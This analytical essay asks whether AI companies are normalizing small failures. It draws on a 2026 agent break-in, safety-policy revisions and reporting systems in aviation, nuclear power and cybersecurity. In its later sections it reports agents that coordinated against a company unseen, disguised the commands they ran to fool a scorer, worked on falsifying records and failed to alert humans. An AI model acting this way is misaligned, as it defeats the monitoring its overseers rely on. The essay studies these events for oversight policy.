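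OpenAI also now requires monitoring of the agents' reasoning whenever its more capable models are given tools in training or tests. If staff receive one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If that rule had applied on June 27 and the alert had been classed as that severe, staff would have had to show that it was false to keep the test running.

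The postmortems are more detailed than what most companies publish after a data breach. OpenAI's is 37 pages long, and METR and Redwood's is 91. OpenAI also gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' raw reasoning. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of July 7 to 13, and its own report leaves out the instructions it had given the agents.

OpenAI's failure to disclose the German wiki incident, which became public nine days later, was a more serious omission. The incident closely resembled the early stages of the Hugging Face attack. Nolan (2026) reports that the company confirmed it only after Reuters had published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such behavior. The company had been open about the failure that was already widely known, but was slower to disclose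 this one, which few people had noticed.

### Drift or learning?

Barkett and colleagues argue that all four mechanisms behind the normalization of deviance already operate in AI companies. Production pressure comes from competition between developers and between the US and China, so people who want to delay a release have to justify the delay. False assurance comes from passed tests and uneventful releases, each of which makes the next release easier to approve. Structural secrecy arises because safety researchers and the managers who decide on releases work in different parts of the company. Independent oversight is weak because developers write their own safety policies, run the tests and judge the results.

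The evidence from OpenAI supports the first three to different degrees. The emails about the release schedule are a clear case of production pressure, if the newspaper's account is complete. The July crash is a good example of structural secrecy. False assurance is harder to show, since the on-call staff may have let the test continue because they misunderstood the alert, rather than because earlier escapes had reassured them.

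The argument that oversight has eroded is weaker, because AI companies never had strong independent oversight to begin with. Outside scrutiny has probably increased, now that METR and other groups are working inside two of the largest developers. That scrutiny still depends on the companies' permission, which makes it easier to lose.

Barkett and colleagues concede that they have no conclusive evidence that AI companies are normalizing deviance. Safety researchers have resigned and companies have rewritten their policies, but this could also happen in organizations that were learning under difficult conditions. AI companies also talk about these dangers much more than NASA or Boeing did before their disasters. It is hard to tell from any single decision whether a company is learning or normalizing deviance, so Barkett and colleagues propose a test based on many revisions of companies' safety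 policies. If companies are learning, their policies should change after new safety findings, usually by becoming stricter. If they are normalizing deviance, their policies should loosen after competitors' moves.

The public record offers a few revisions on which to try this.

| Date | Change | Direction | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI allowed itself to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | Looser | Competition |
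| February 2026 | Anthropic removed its unilateral commitments to pause | Looser | Mainly competition |
| August 2026 | OpenAI required more monitoring and set the 30-minute rule | Stricter | The Hugging Face break-in |
| September 2026 | OpenAI promised rules for disclosing misbehavior | Stricter | Outsiders' discovery of the wiki incident |

Anthropic's change is the most important for the test. In February 2026, it dropped a commitment, in place since 2023, to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't make them safe enough. TIME's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026) quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, arguing that it made little sense for Anthropic to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead. This is very close to what Barkett and colleagues say normalization would look like. In November, a statement organized by the Center for AI Safety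 called Anthropic "not a safe AI company," and its organizers cited the February decision.

But Anthropic made this decision knowingly, and announced it with a date and reasons. The new policy also committed the company to publishing regular risk reports, which gave METR more to criticize. The decision is closer in form to deliberate tolerance than to what happened at NASA, although the policy doesn't state how much risk is acceptable if rivals keep developing AI. Kaplan's argument may be right, since a careful company that stops alone could leave AI development to careless ones. But if every company makes the same argument about the others, none of them will stop.

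Judging by these four revisions, companies loosened their promises about what they would give up even if rivals didn't, but tightened their daily procedures after something went wrong. Both explanations may therefore be partly true, since a company can learn a lot about monitoring agents while becoming less willing to stop building more powerful ones.

Four hand-picked examples can't settle the question. The test is also weak because leading developers release models so often that almost any policy change will follow a competitor's move by a few weeks, and serious safety findings have become frequent too. Researchers would need to look at the reasons companies gave at the time, or compare revisions made after unusually quiet and busy periods. They should also have people who don't know the dates judge whether each revision is looser or stricter.

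A simpler check is whether OpenAI has kept to its own danger threshold. After the break-in, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the models seemed to have reached "Critical," the highest level of danger in the company's risk policy. OpenAI did not directly answer the magazine's questions about this. It has since rated GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for hacking ability, and has released both. OpenAI acknowledged that these two models had reached the threshold, whereas a drifting organization might have pretended they had not. Whether it kept to the limit now depends on whether its safeguards are as strong as the policy requires at that level.

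### Was the reaction too strong?

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe the public reaction as "fierce" even though the harm was relatively small. They have argued for years that AI is a powerful but ordinary technology, and they usually think others exaggerate its dangers. They regard the incidents mainly as failures of security, and they credit people who worry about AI safety with keeping up the pressure on companies. They also admit that they had been too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions.

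Many cybersecurity specialists think the incidents revealed carelessness rather than a new level of hacking ability. In Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins called OpenAI's first announcement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second." Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* takes nearly the opposite view, that few people were ready to face what the break-in implied. Its writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

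People who reacted strongly to the break-in at Hugging Face were mostly responding to the fact that the agents had worked together for days against a real company without anyone directing them and without their developer knowing. The reaction was out of proportion to the damage. The Canvas breach affected far more people but caused no comparable argument about the future of the software industry. Airlines learned from near misses only when the danger was obvious, so a frightening incident with little damage may be unusually useful.

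The complaint about carelessness also doesn't make the incidents less worrying. OpenAI found that the tendency to attack its infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when it used its public chatbot's instructions and surrounding software. If such a large reduction was available, the company could have prevented much of the danger, which raises the question of why it didn't.

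### Has attention faded?

In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who said the growing use of AI made them feel more concerned than excited rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023. It was 51% in 2024 and 50% in 2025, so concern had leveled off well before the Hugging Face break-in, even as the models improved rapidly. If answers to the same question showed a clear jump after July 2026, the incidents would be a plausible cause. A poll with different wording would be weak evidence of change.

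Politicians changed their behavior. Before July, they were in some cases asking less of AI companies. Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's AI safety law, says OpenAI and others successfully lobbied to remove wording that would have forced OpenAI to disclose an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

In September, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, publicly raised the intrusion into the Medicare statistics site, although the agent had reached no personal information. The same month, the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Mills reports that the incidents had also led top AI executives to call for slower development and stronger regulation. California filed its suit in November.

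The prime minister's comment on a minor intrusion, two months after a more serious one, suggests that officials had not become used to AI incidents. But the Medicare site belonged to his own government, so he had reason to respond regardless of the general level of concern. Canada's government reacted more quietly to the failed attempts on its archives, saying only that it knew of the reports and had no sign of a compromise.

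Attention to each incident will probably fall as more become public, and some of that decline will be reasonable. OpenAI says the Hugging Face break-in is still the most severe case it has found, and readers would soon tire of equally heavy coverage of every failed login attempt. Researchers could test for habituation by comparing the coverage and official responses that the break-ins by Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models received with those that the next break-in of similar severity receives.

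## Whether tolerated small failures hide the approach of a large one

Ceasing to pay attention to small AI incidents does little harm if they are unrelated to any larger failure, but it can do a great deal if they are precursors, meaning small failures that share a cause with a possible large one. Whether small failures predict large ones is a separate question from whether tolerating them makes people less likely to notice the warning, because an organization might ignore failures that are excellent predictors or be right to ignore failures that predict nothing.

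### Heinrich's triangle

The best-known claim that small failures predict large ones comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In the 1930s he concluded that for every major injury at work there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that injured nobody. Safety managers still draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top. Heinrich also believed that minor and major accidents generally had the same causes. If so, a company that halved its minor accidents could expect about half as many deaths.

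Nobody can check the ratio, because Heinrich's original data are no longer available. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* reports another objection from the safety writer Fred Manuele, who noticed that Heinrich changed the ratio in later editions of his book without explaining why.

*Preventing Serious Injuries & Fatalities*, an article from the American Society of Safety Professionals, describes a later study of two years of accident records from seven multinational companies. Minor injuries did outnumber serious ones, but the ratio varied from company to company. The researchers judged that 21% of the reported cases could realistically have killed or seriously injured someone. An injury log doesn't show which ones, because a broken foot looks the same in the log whether the worker stepped on a rock in the parking lot or a forklift ran over it.

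Suppose a company has 100 injuries a year, and 21 of them could have been fatal. It buys lifting equipment and prevents 50 of the other 79, mostly strained backs. Its injury rate halves, but its workers are as likely to die as before. National figures are consistent with this. Over ten years, the US rate of recorded nonfatal injuries fell 34%, while the death rate fell 12.5%.

The researchers also found that dangerous and harmless cases had different causes. Failures in life-saving procedures, such as those for working at heights, accounted for 42% of the dangerous cases and none of the harmless ones. This finding is partly circular. The researchers rated a fall from a scaffold as dangerous because of the scaffold, so the dangerous cases were likely to involve rules about scaffolds. The national figures are better evidence, because nobody had to judge what might have happened.

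Small failures can still help predict deaths. In *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 US mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether a mine's accidents in one year predicted a death there in the next. Each additional accident without an injury raised the odds of a death by 8%, or by 2% after they allowed for the mine's size and its other injuries. At 2% each, ten more such accidents would raise the odds by about 22%, so a 1% chance of a death would become about 1.2%.

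Injuries that kept workers off for a few days had no significant effect after the same adjustment, although they were more serious than accidents that hurt nobody. This is probably because mines have to report an accident without injuries only if it is a dangerous type, such as a roof fall, a gas explosion or a hoist failure, so regulators had already picked out events that could share a cause with a fatal accident. The type of small failure seems to matter more than how many there are, though even the right type is a weak predictor.

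### Heavy tails in breach sizes

Data breaches vary enormously in size. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, examined 956 breaches from 2000 to 2008. Above a threshold of about 70,000 stolen records, the sizes followed a power law:

chance that a breach involves at least V records = (70,000 / V)^0.7

Under this formula, a tenfold increase in size makes breaches only about five times as rare. Of 1,000 breaches above the threshold, about 200 would exceed 700,000 records, 40 would exceed 7 million and 8 would exceed 70 million. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) reports that, in later data, breaches of more than 50,000 records made up less than 10% of events but more than 99% of the stolen records.

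Experience of ordinary breaches can therefore be very misleading. If an insurer has handled 20 breaches above Maillart and Sornette's threshold, there is a 44% chance (0.96 to the power of 20) that none exceeded 7 million records. In that case, the insurer's staff might conclude that breaches that large hardly ever happen.

Maillart and Sornette also inferred that once attackers are inside an organization, stealing many records is about as easy as stealing a few. If that is right, a small breach often exposes a weakness that could have caused a large one, which would make the small breach a precursor. But they inferred this from the sizes of breaches and organizations, without studying how individual attacks unfolded. Even if they are right, no one could use the inference to predict when a large breach was coming.

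Researchers disagree about whether breaches have been getting worse. Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest (2016), in *Hype and heavy tails*, analyzed 2,253 US breaches from 2005 to 2015 and found no growth in size or frequency. They thought the apparent surge came from the heavy tail of breach sizes, since a few huge breaches in one year can raise the average by chance. People who saw a crisis in those averages were overreacting to chance variation, which is the opposite mistake to habituation.

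Wheatley and colleagues found that the power-law exponent for large breaches fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015, which means the most extreme sizes became more common among them. Edwards and colleagues' result could also be right. Their model allowed the typical breach size to change over time but not the spread of sizes, so it could have missed a change that affected only the largest breaches.

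Wheatley and colleagues also estimated that the largest possible breach was then about 200 million records. But their data left out the largest breach that had already happened. In 2013 attackers stole data from all 3 billion Yahoo accounts, which the company didn't fully disclose until 2017.

### How tolerance weakens the signal

An organization that tolerates small failures can overlook the information in them because its threshold for concern rises, as NASA's did with seal erosion. Staff may also record a precursor to a large failure as a routine fault. According to Barkett and colleagues, before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators handled minor anomalies informally because they couldn't treat every one as a possible crisis. Their workarounds were adequate until a relief valve stuck open and the operators faced a combination of readings their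 training hadn't covered.

People may also stop reporting incidents. Suppose 100 incidents happen in a year and staff report 60% of them. The next year there are 150, but staff have noticed that nobody acts on their reports, and they report only 30%. Managers see the count fall from 60 to 45 and think the problem has shrunk by a quarter, when it has grown by half. Edwards and colleagues cite informal surveys of security professionals that put the share of unreported incidents at 60% to 89%. When the unreported share is that uncertain, managers could easily miss a large change in the number of incidents.

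Even an attentive organization has trouble separating precursors from harmless incidents when precursors are rare. Suppose ten of its 10,000 incidents are precursors of a disaster, and its reviewers catch 90% of precursors but wrongly flag 5% of harmless incidents. They will flag nine precursors and about 500 harmless incidents, so fewer than 2% of their flags will be correct. If 21% of incidents were dangerous, as in the study of seven companies, about 83% of the same reviewers' flags would be correct.

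| | Ten precursors | 2,100 dangerous incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Total incidents | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 9 | 1,890 |
| Wrongly flagged | 500 | 395 |
| Share of flags that are real | 1.8% | 83% |

When precursors are rare, anyone who follows up the flags will find nothing about 98 times out of 100. They will probably start closing cases faster, and their manager may reasonably ask whether the work is worth the cost. The organization can then miss all nine precursors without anyone being lazy or dishonest. Globaïa's *The Risks* reports that the OECD's monitor of AI incidents holds more than 14,000 entries, so anyone searching it for precursors of an AI disaster could face much the same problem.

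### Horizon

The British Post Office's Horizon scandal shows how recurring software faults can hide serious harm. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, found shortfalls they couldn't explain. The Post Office held them responsible and made them repay the money. Courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, false accounting and similar offenses in cases that relied on Horizon's figures.

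Fujitsu's support staff logged many of the faults and often dealt with them one branch at a time. In 2006 an engineer wrote that one fault had been around for years and affected a number of branches most weeks. Yet helpline staff often told subpostmasters that nobody else had the problem. Each subpostmaster could see only their own shortfall, and the people who could have compared branches treated the faults as routine support work.

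In 2010, staff from the Post Office and Fujitsu discussed a bug in Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, that had affected about 60 branches. Their notes record a concern that news of the bug could affect court cases in which subpostmasters were disputing Horizon's figures. In 2019, a High Court judge found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust." The public inquiry reported in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the scandal.

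In the Horizon case, the shortfalls and prosecutions were themselves the disaster, spread across hundreds of branches and many years. They didn't lead up to a single larger failure, so a manager watching for a dramatic breakdown would have missed what was happening.

Cost shifting explains the Post Office case better than unnoticed drift does, because some staff knew about the faults and subpostmasters paid for the shortfalls. If the Post Office had had to cover every unexplained shortfall itself, it would have had a much stronger reason to ask whether the software was at fault.

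### The catastrophe that didn't come

Decades of data breaches and other cyberattacks are the best evidence that tolerance can be reasonable, because nothing like the disaster some people predicted has happened. In 1991 the security writer Winn Schwartau warned the US Congress of an "electronic Pearl Harbor." In 2012 Leon Panetta, then defense secretary, predicted a cyberattack that would cause physical destruction and loss of life on that scale.

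The cyberattacks that did happen were serious but limited. The 2026 essay *Warning shots for AI existential risk* describes a 2015 attack that cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and a 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline that caused fuel shortages in the southeastern US. The costliest cyberattack, NotPetya in 2017, did an estimated $10 billion of damage worldwide. Companies that did not rebuild their systems after every breach may have judged the danger better than the people who predicted a catastrophe.

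Thirty-five years without a catastrophe is strong evidence against the most alarming forecasts. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of 35 years without a catastrophe would have been 2.5% (0.9^35). At 2% a year it would have been 49%, so the record can't rule out a risk of that size. If the distribution of harm is heavy-tailed, a catastrophe with a 2% annual chance could still account for most of the expected harm. The warnings may also have helped prevent a catastrophe, since governments and companies spent heavily on defense.

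### What past survival says about AI

A clean record is mainly evidence about the system that produced it. AI developers replace their leading models every few months, so they never build a long record for any of them. NASA had a similar problem when its managers were reassured by the Titan rocket's record. Barkett and colleagues want every new generation of models to have its own evidence of safety.

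Some evidence about one model applies to the next, because successive models often share training methods, staff and monitoring software. But evidence of a problem is a better guide to the next model than evidence of safety. A company that forgot to monitor one model's tests could easily forget again, whereas the successor to a harmless model may do a great deal of harm if the earlier model was harmless only because it wasn't capable of much.

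Later models may also be better at hiding what they do. Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ajeya Cotra*) that it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." The agents had left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read, but they had also been working on ways to falsify their records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another.

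The investigators discovered this on the second-to-last day of their work. The agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer, but the same methods could have misled people reading the transcripts. Cotra thinks the agents could easily have concealed much more if they had been trying to deceive human investigators. People also can't count on agents to report one another. Globaïa notes that in roughly 1,300 transcripts, three to six agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

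Cotra wrote that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the break-in felt more than halfway to an AI takeover. This is an impression, and no agreed scale exists to check it against. In late August she also made the more specific forecast that, within about six months, agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. This can be tested more directly, but failing to find such an operation wouldn't prove her wrong, because agents might be able to run one without doing so, and a hidden operation would be hard to find.

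Kapoor and Narayanan draw nearly the opposite lesson from the same events. They think the incidents support their continuity hypothesis, roughly the idea that AI's dangers grow gradually enough for people to notice and respond. The agents' misbehavior became public when the agents were still far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. They would deal with specific dangers as they emerge, starting with hacking, and are cautiously optimistic that methods of controlling agents can keep pace if companies invest enough in them.

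One weakness in this argument is that people can judge only the misbehavior they have found. If nine agents in ten were clumsy and the tenth hid its tracks perfectly, investigators would find only clumsy agents. This objection is partly answered by the searches after the break-in, which uncovered many older incidents that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI says it has found none more severe than the break-in.

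In the weeks before the break-in, OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs but let testing continue. This supports Kapoor and Narayanan's view that warnings will appear, but not that companies will use them. Gradual change gives a company time to act, but the company may waste that time if it has become used to small escapes.

### The debate over warning shots

Long before 2026, people worried about AI were arguing about whether a warning would lead to action. Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, defined a warning shot as an event that changes the outlook of a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers. Under this definition, an event that everyone ignores isn't a warning shot, however much danger it reveals.

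According to *Preparing for a warning shot*, early arguments about AI risk often assumed there would be no meaningful warning before a catastrophe. That assumption now looks weaker, but many skeptics doubted instead that a warning would change much. Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, pointed to COVID-19, which killed millions of people without leading governments to prepare adequately for a worse pandemic.

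Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, argues in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* that people will recognize a warning only if they already understand the danger. She imagines an AI system killing several thousand intensive-care patients. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty software update, and by the time investigators find the real cause, much of the public has moved on.

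A comment under Elmore's essay quotes the writer Gwern Branwen, who made a similar point after Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. By definition, a warning shot does little damage, so anyone who wants to dismiss it can call it a minor bug. After enough patches and jokes, people come to see the behavior as normal. Gwern compares this to how people cite the Cold War's near misses as proof that nuclear war was never likely.

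Another commenter replied that accidents are useful mainly because they give engineers a real failure to study, as plane crashes do. The Hugging Face break-in partly supports this, because it exposed a specific gap in monitoring for OpenAI to fix, which no general warning about AI could have done. But two employees had already warned executives about monitoring, so the company needed more than technical information to act.

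*Warning shots for AI existential risk* lists conditions for a warning to succeed. The event has to happen early enough, make a strong and sudden impression, surprise people and be clearly linked to AI. It also has to turn people against further AI development, and somebody must have a suitable policy ready. According to the essay, the Colonial Pipeline attack made a much stronger impression than the more sophisticated attacks on Ukraine's power grid because it caused fuel shortages and Americans had to line up for gasoline.

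The Hugging Face break-in met several of these conditions. It was sudden, it surprised many experts, and OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible. But it disrupted few people's lives. It led to pauses in training, a lawsuit and new monitoring rules, more than one would expect from Soares's argument. Companies still kept building more powerful models. The essay favors an immediate halt to that work, so by its standard the warning failed. Someone who mainly wanted better monitoring could call it a partial success.

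### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The two sides can explain many of the same events, so they should say in advance which observations would change their minds.

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| Investigators of a serious AI failure find earlier incidents with the same cause that staff had closed as routine | Tolerance hid the danger |
| They find no earlier incidents, even after a thorough search | Small failures don't always give warning, or the agents concealed them |
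| Models become much more capable, but companies keep catching misbehavior early and serious harm stays rare | Kapoor and Narayanan's continuity hypothesis |
| The same minor failures recur for years without growing worse, and whoever could prevent them pays for the damage | Tolerance was reasonable |

Investigators who look for warning signs after a disaster are prone to hindsight bias, because they already know which cause to look for. In a fairer test, reviewers would sort incidents into precursors and harmless faults before anyone knew what came next. The small failures would have contained a usable warning if later serious failures shared causes with the marked precursors more often than with the other incidents.

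Reviewers would also need to agree on categories beforehand. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes five warning levels. At Level 1, signs appear only in research or controlled tests, while Level 2 includes isolated incidents in systems in use. The Hugging Face break-in began in a test and damaged a real company's systems, so two analysts could reasonably put it at different levels.

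The delay between an incident and its discovery would be easier to measure. If companies search equally hard after each new model and find its misbehavior sooner, that would strengthen Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Growing delays, or more incidents that outsiders find first, would support Cotra's.

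## Practices that keep small failures informative

Reviewers can tell which small failures are precursors and which are harmless only if someone reports them. The first person to notice a failure is often the one who might be punished for it, so a reporting system has to protect that person. It also needs people who can analyze the reports and someone who is required to act on them.

### Confidential reports in aviation

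On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way into Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began collecting reports of close calls in 1975. Few pilots wanted to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 the FAA handed the job to NASA, which has no power over them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can submit reports to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System.

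NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report, and the FAA may not use the report to punish its author. If the FAA learns of a violation in some other way, it will still waive the fine or suspension, as long as the pilot reported it within ten days, did not break the rule on purpose and has no other violation in the past five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

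NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, send alerts about urgent hazards to the FAA, airports and manufacturers. The recipients do not have to act on them.

People file more than 100,000 reports a year with NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, so they evidently trust it. It is much harder to show that the reports save lives. Flying became far safer after the system began in 1976, but airlines also got better engines, simulators and collision warnings. NASA cautions that voluntary reports can't be used to measure how often something happens.

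Reporting also helps only if someone acts on the reports. In January 2025, an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. In data from October 2021 to December 2024, investigators later found 15,214 times when a helicopter and a commercial plane near that airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of these cases, the aircraft were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The FAA already had data that could have revealed the pattern, and pilots had reported close calls with helicopters there to NASA.

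### Independent investigators

Those investigators came from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which Congress separated from the Department of Transportation in 1975. Aircraft operators must notify it of accidents and some serious incidents. The NTSB lets the airline and the manufacturer help gather facts, since they know the aircraft best, but it determines the cause without them. It then publishes its full report and most of the evidence.

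Under federal law, people suing for damages cannot use the board's report in court. This protects the investigation, but victims can still use the underlying facts to seek damages from the airline.

The NTSB can't order anyone to carry out its recommendations, but the Department of Transportation must respond in writing within 90 days to those it receives and explain any refusal. Recipients have adopted more than 80% of the board's recommendations. That rate shows the board has influence, although it may sometimes have recommended changes it expected recipients to accept.

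### Peer review after Three Mile Island

A close call preceded the accident at Three Mile Island. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators mistakenly cut back the emergency cooling water. They were running the reactor at only 9% power and found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed the reactor urged colleagues to warn other plants. The warning still hadn't gone out in March 1979, when operators at Three Mile Island made the same mistake at nearly full power.

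Later that year the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Plants report their problems to the institute, and about every two years a team that includes engineers from other plants spends a couple of weeks observing each plant. The institute grades each plant and keeps its findings from the public, but chief executives hear one another's grades at a private meeting, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. In 1987 regulators closed Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant after learning that operators slept on duty. The next year the institute told the company's directors that its management of the plant was unacceptable, and the chairman and president soon left.

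Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor per year in 1980 to fewer than one by the late 1990s. The government also tightened inspections after Three Mile Island, so nobody can say how much of the decline was due to peer review. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The corrosion had gone on for years, even though both the institute and the government had visited the plant during that time.

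### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022 as a rough equivalent of the NTSB for computer security. Its members were officials and private-sector experts. It could not compel anyone to testify, and nobody had to respond to its recommendations.

Its most important report, in April 2024, was about Chinese hackers who had read email at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce departments. They had forged logins with a Microsoft signing key from 2016. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after the procedure contributed to a large outage. It had no automatic warning that a key was too old. The board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate. Microsoft accepted the criticism and tied part of its top executives' pay to security. It also corrected a mistaken public explanation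 of how the hackers might have obtained the key, after the board repeatedly asked about it.

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed every member of the Cyber Safety Review Board, along with the Department of Homeland Security's other advisers. The board had been investigating Salt Typhoon's attacks on phone companies and never published its findings. A president had created the board by executive order, so the next president could dismiss all its members at once. The NTSB is better protected because it was established by statute, though the president removed one of its members that year too.

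| Practice | Who reports | What protects them | Who analyzes | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation Safety Reporting System | Individual aviation workers | Anonymity and limited immunity | NASA | Nobody |
| NTSB | Aircraft operators | Courts exclude its reports from damages suits | Its own investigators | The Department of Transportation must reply |
| Nuclear peer review | Plants | Confidentiality | The institute and engineers from other plants | The plant, under pressure from its peers and insurer |
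| Cyber Safety Review Board | Companies that chose to cooperate | Confidential handling of sensitive material | Officials and private experts | Nobody |

### Stop limits

A stop limit is a rule, set before an incident, that halts an activity when a measurement crosses a stated threshold. Without one, people tend to judge each new failure against the last. Suppose a team accepts any damage up to 20% worse than the worst it has accepted so far. After six increases of 20%, it will be tolerating about three times the original damage (1.2^6 ≈ 2.99), although no single increase looked large. A fixed limit of 20% above the original damage would have stopped the team at the second increase.

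People also set limits more honestly before they know whose launch the limits will delay. Anyone who wants to continue past a limit then has to argue for an exception.

Nuclear plants run under limits of this kind. The standard rules for US reactors require operators to begin shutting down the reactor if an emergency diesel generator is out of service for more than 72 hours. Some plants now have 14 days, but each had to submit an analysis of the added risk and get approval from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

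A limit still depends on someone measuring properly. The Davis-Besse nuclear plant's license allowed no leaks through the wall of the reactor's pressure system. Staff kept finding acid deposits but blamed them on leaky joints, where the license allowed some leakage. In late 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted an order to shut the plant for inspection, then let the owner keep running it until February 2002.

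One objection to limits is that whoever writes them can also rewrite them. NASA's booster manager waived his own launch constraint for flight after flight, and AI companies write, interpret and revise their own safety policies. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little catastrophic risk, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. A company can therefore weaken a limit without changing its wording, by deciding that the limit hasn't been reached.

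Barkett and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, requiring positive evidence of safety at each stage, and letting people who don't report to those in charge of shipping halt a release. Companies could also let an outsider decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, and wait several months before loosening any limit. The delay would keep executives from changing a rule as soon as it became inconvenient, though it would not stop a determined company.

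### Outside assessors at AI companies

Outsiders need inside information to make such decisions, and two developers have begun to provide some. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and publish their conclusions.

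Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, sets out the terms on which Anthropic gives independent researchers employee-level access, and quotes the company's comparison with the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners, however, work for the government, and the bank can't remove them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details.

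| Assessor | Access | Publication | Redaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people with company laptops, office space and much the same tools as Anthropic's own risk teams | Anthropic can't veto a report | Anthropic can require it in preset categories, such as customer data and model architecture |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports; nothing based on talks with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
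| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, at least one of them internal, and selected safety tests | One report, with no results on internal-only models | OpenAI can request it for any non-public information |

METR's other team, at OpenAI, will look for misbehavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will mainly report to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

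Transluce says its access is not "employee-like." It takes no payment from OpenAI and will give the board's safety committee an unredacted copy of its findings. It will also disclose which access requests OpenAI refused. The right to disclose refusals is valuable because a company has less to gain from refusing when the refusal will be public.

Limits on assessors talking to staff may matter most. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo can talk freely only with people OpenAI has approved beforehand. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen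 the relationships.

An assessor who meets only approved contacts could easily miss something other staff have seen, just as OpenAI's own leaders missed the agents' message board. A pilot who writes to NASA, by contrast, doesn't need the airline to confirm the report.

Redaction can also leave readers with a conclusion and little of the evidence behind it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, a much broader scope than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the material could speed up other developers.

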